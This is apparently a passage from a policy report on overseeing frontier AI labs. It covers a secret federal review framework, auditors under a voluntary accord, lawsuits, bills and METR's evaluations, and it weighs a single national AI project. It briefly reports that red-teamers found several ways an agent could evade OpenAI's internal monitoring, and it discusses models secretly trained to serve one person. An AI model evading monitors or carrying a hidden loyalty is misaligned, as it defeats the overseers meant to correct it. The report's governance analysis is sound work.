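The White House finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in August, an official told The Next Web, but it would not say what the framework contained. The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only the companies taking part would learn the details. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know by then which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few capable overseers outside the United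 States, because it tests unreleased American models.

A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had seen it in advance, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out. A large lab that knows the threshold can plan its releases around it, but a small lab that hasn't seen the framework has to guess where the threshold is.

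The NSA also sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch its errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings, and their money comes from the Defense Department rather than the AI companies, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

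### Auditors under the September accord

On 29 September the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and a voluntary accord that six companies signed. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also called the accord "morally binding". Its text left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

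The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

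The companies will choose their auditors and presumably pay them. Financial auditing had a similar weakness. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that proved badly misleading. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. AI auditors have no such inspectors, and Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit them. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

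### State lawsuits and federal bills

State attorneys general can sue a lab whether or not it has made any commitments. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

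Such suits can force a company to hand over internal documents, and a settlement can bind it for years. In 1998 the big tobacco companies settled with 46 states, accepting limits on their marketing and opening millions of pages of their files to the public. But the states sued decades after smoking had begun killing people. Lawsuits are well suited to harms that happen often and leave evidence, but they are much less useful against a disaster that has not happened yet.

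Congress could give regulators the power to act earlier. By 4 December its members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
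- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power both to inspect a lab and to stop it, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Some Republicans not involved in that bill also want compulsory testing. Sen. Josh Hawley told Roll Call (2026) that he would go further than Trump's June order and enact his bill with Sen. Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme.

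### What METR could see

The most detailed outside accounts of the labs come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It has no legal right to enter a lab, so each review starts with an invitation and an agreement on what it may publish.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of the method. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to catastrophe, and it showed METR both the full and redacted drafts. METR warned that its methods would not yet work against a developer that tried to game the review. METR (2026) reviewed a later, similar report in March 2026, again using an unredacted copy.

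In May METR (2026) was more critical, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and the wording of its questions. METR added in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence.

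The autumn assessment of Anthropic was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

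METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is credible, because rivals would want to copy a way to speed up AI research, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot examine.

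METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public account of its research speed was considerably more reassuring than its private one, though neither was false. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

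The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for faster research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR may have influenced this, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. The assessment also led many people outside the company to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

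METR's work at OpenAI produced a more concrete change. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI then reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

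Three weeks is generous compared with an earlier investigation of OpenAI's agents, for which the company first planned to have METR on its premises for two days. It let METR return twice when the data proved inadequate. A company that decides how long investigators stay has much influence over what they find, even if it behaves well, and a company with something serious to hide could decline to invite them.

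### The same channels in a consolidated project

If the federal government ran a single frontier project, officials would no longer need the labs' consent to inspect it, but several other ways of finding and correcting mistakes would get worse.

| Channel | What would grow stronger | What would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | It would control the budget, and its auditors could examine the spending | Few members could read classified work |
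| Courts | Judges could enforce limits written into the project's founding law | Government immunity and secrecy would block many lawsuits |
| Regulators | They would have fewer sites and managers to check | The president would appoint the heads of both the regulator and the project |
| Outside evaluators | A law could guarantee them access | They would need clearances and might be unable to publish |
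| Press | Federal records law, which does not cover private labs, would apply | The law exempts classified records, and leaking them can be a crime |
| Whistleblowers | Staff could go to an inspector general or a congressional committee | They could rarely go to the public or to another lab |
| Customers | They could complain to elected officials | They could not switch to a domestic rival |

Customers and states could still sue a private monopoly, and its work might not be classified, but it would also have no domestic rivals.

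#### Inspection does not need a merger

A single project would leave fewer places to inspect, which is a modest advantage. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, though there are dozens of plants and they belong to different companies. Congress could likewise station inspectors at four or five labs.

Keeping several labs also lets an inspector compare them. When METR used only Anthropic's models, it estimated that scores since October 2025 were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. The comparison let METR ask whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, either of which might explain the difference.

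#### Suing the government

States would have much less leverage over a federal AI project than they have over OpenAI. In April 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past breaches of pollution laws at Fernald, a plant that processed uranium for nuclear weapons. Congress changed the federal waste law that October to let states impose such fines. A state could penalise a federal AI project only if Congress allowed it.

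Private citizens would also have trouble holding a joint project to account in court. In 1987 an appeals court dismissed claims by people who blamed their cancers on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. It held that the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions about testing and public warnings were policy choices that people could not sue the government over. Congress set up a compensation scheme three years later, but the courts had not made the tests safer.

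Secrecy is another obstacle to oversight. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who had died in it. The government said the aircraft had been carrying secret equipment, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described maintenance failures and gave no details of the equipment. A judge asked to review an accident at a classified AI project could be just as reluctant to check the government's claim of secrecy.

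#### Secret information and the people who hold it

Congress can investigate secret work if it is determined enough. From 2009 to 2014, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee read more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects, and the committee published a damning summary. But the staff started seven years after the interrogations began, and an AI project could train many generations of models in that time. They also had to work in a building that the CIA provided, and CIA employees secretly searched some of their files. A permanent committee with its own technical staff would be faster, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was such a committee and became an advocate for the programme it oversaw.

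Official channels for whistleblowers can fail in a similar way. In 2019 an inspector general judged that a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president was credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. The head of an AI project should have no power to hold back such a complaint.

Journalists might face restrictions even on information they had worked out themselves. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had no access to classified documents. The government relied on the "born secret" rule for nuclear information. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

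### The argument from concentrated power

Forethought thinks that merging the Western labs would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It calls the question very uncertain and this conclusion only its current best guess.

The argument is that a single project would have more resources and fewer rivals than any lab has now, so fewer people outside it would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less need to prove that its AI serves its users rather than its developers.

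Forethought then considers everyone else's access to advanced AI. Competing companies have a reason to sell better models sooner and more cheaply, since a rival will otherwise take their customers, but a monopoly could keep its best model to itself without losing any business. If advanced AI comes to do much of the work in research, business and government, people without access to it would lose a great deal of influence.

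A third source of power would be the government. Any frontier lab will probably work closely with Washington, but a president can give a single project more attention than each of five. The single project would also get more government resources and become harder to distinguish from the government.

In the worst case, a small group could use these advantages to seize permanent control. The group would have a model that nobody else could match, and might train it with a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to work for everyone but would serve one person when told to. Fewer independent experts would be able to find out. Forethought also expects that fewer people would have a say in how society develops, even without a coup.

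A well-designed project could have rules that limit its powers, require it to publish its risk analyses widely and keep it at some distance from the president. Forethought replies that a powerful project could later ignore these policies, whereas a company competing for survival has to behave competitively. The case against merging depends most on the premise that the project could ignore its policies, and much of that case would disappear if a law could reliably bind it.

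One objection is that a handful of firms already hold this kind of power. Forethought accepts that a merger would matter less if power was going to become concentrated anyway. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 also suggest that a president can already influence several labs at once. Still, someone planning a coup would need only one company's help after a merger, whereas now they would have to secure the help of several, or at least be sure that none of them would help the other side.

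The claim that rivals would expose a secret loyalty in a lab's model is weaker. Rivals can test the models a lab sells, but a coup would more likely use a model the lab had never released. Finding a secret loyalty in that model would take an honest employee or someone with the kind of access METR has. Competition protects against this danger mainly because other groups would also have powerful models.

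Another objection is that the project need not belong to one country. Under MacAskill's Intelsat-style design, for example, a president who wanted to misuse the model would need the consent of several allied governments, none of which would have much reason to help him. That would be a stronger check than an American board whose members he had appointed. But a host country could still seize the data centres. The design would also do little for countries outside the coalition, because the members might all benefit from keeping the best models to themselves.

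### Bostrom's open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes spreading ownership instead of putting governments in charge. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares around the world, including to foreign governments. The host government could still regulate, for example by banning an unsafe product or stopping work on more advanced models until they met its standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several, and notes that current arrangements already roughly resemble his model.

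He hopes foreign investors would feel less need to race if they owned part of the leading company. Powerful people everywhere would also have a financial reason to oppose a seizure. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate the products sold in their countries and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction *p* of people share something equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project that benefited all of them equally and nobody else would score about 0.96. He estimates that the world's share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and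 the comparison mostly covers money.

Control could be far more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000, and founders and other key parties might hold class C. Suppose that of every 100 shares, 90 were class A, nine class B and one class C. The total number of votes would be

90 × 1 + 9 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,180,

and the single class C share would have about 85 per cent of them. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would ideally spread votes widely too. A version meant to prevent concentrated power would need much flatter voting.

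Public share ownership helps outsiders see what a company is doing, as Anthropic's filing about its threshold suggests. It would be less help in stopping the company's work, because pension funds and governments that owned a large part of the company would lose money if a regulator halted it. Many of the people best able to demand caution would therefore have a reason not to.

### One pre-training project and many firms

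A merger could also cover only pre-training, the first stage of development, which requires enormous amounts of computing power. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell access to them. The companies would adapt the models for hospitals, programmers or banks.

Officials could then concentrate on a few very large training runs. Customers could still change suppliers, and engineers at many companies would learn enough about the underlying model to notice some of its faults. The project could keep the weights in its own data centres and let companies train through a controlled connection, although this would limit how closely they could examine the model.

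The arrangement has two serious weaknesses. The project would decide which companies got its newest model and when, so it could punish a company that criticized it by making that company wait. Companies could also still race at the later stages of training, which is the problem Jared Kaplan of Anthropic saw in a limit on pre-training alone. If officials limited later training too, they would have to inspect all the companies anyway, and the system would look much more like ordinary regulation.

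### Strong rules for several labs

Regulating separate labs would keep most of the current oversight channels and give some of them legal force. Congress could require labs to make a safety case before the most dangerous steps, give evaluators a right of entry, and let them report to officials without the company's redactions. Under such rules, a regulator could have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The public version of a report could still leave out methods that would help a rival.

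A regulator could also check one lab's claims against what another lab does. If a company said it could not monitor all its training runs, officials could ask why a competitor managed to. They could hire former employees of one lab to inspect another, which is harder when everyone has worked for the same project.

Regulation would not affect the race with China, and a weak regulator might not stop US labs from racing each other. To do that, a regulator would have to know about every large training run and be ready to halt a popular company's work. It would also need enough staff who could understand what the labs showed them, but the labs can pay those people far more. A president could leave the regulator's seats empty, as has happened at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. He could also use the regulator against companies he disliked.

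Separate companies can defend themselves in court. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company sued, and the government had to explain its reasons to judges in public. The head of a federal AI project would have no comparable way to contest an order to loosen the project's safety rules.
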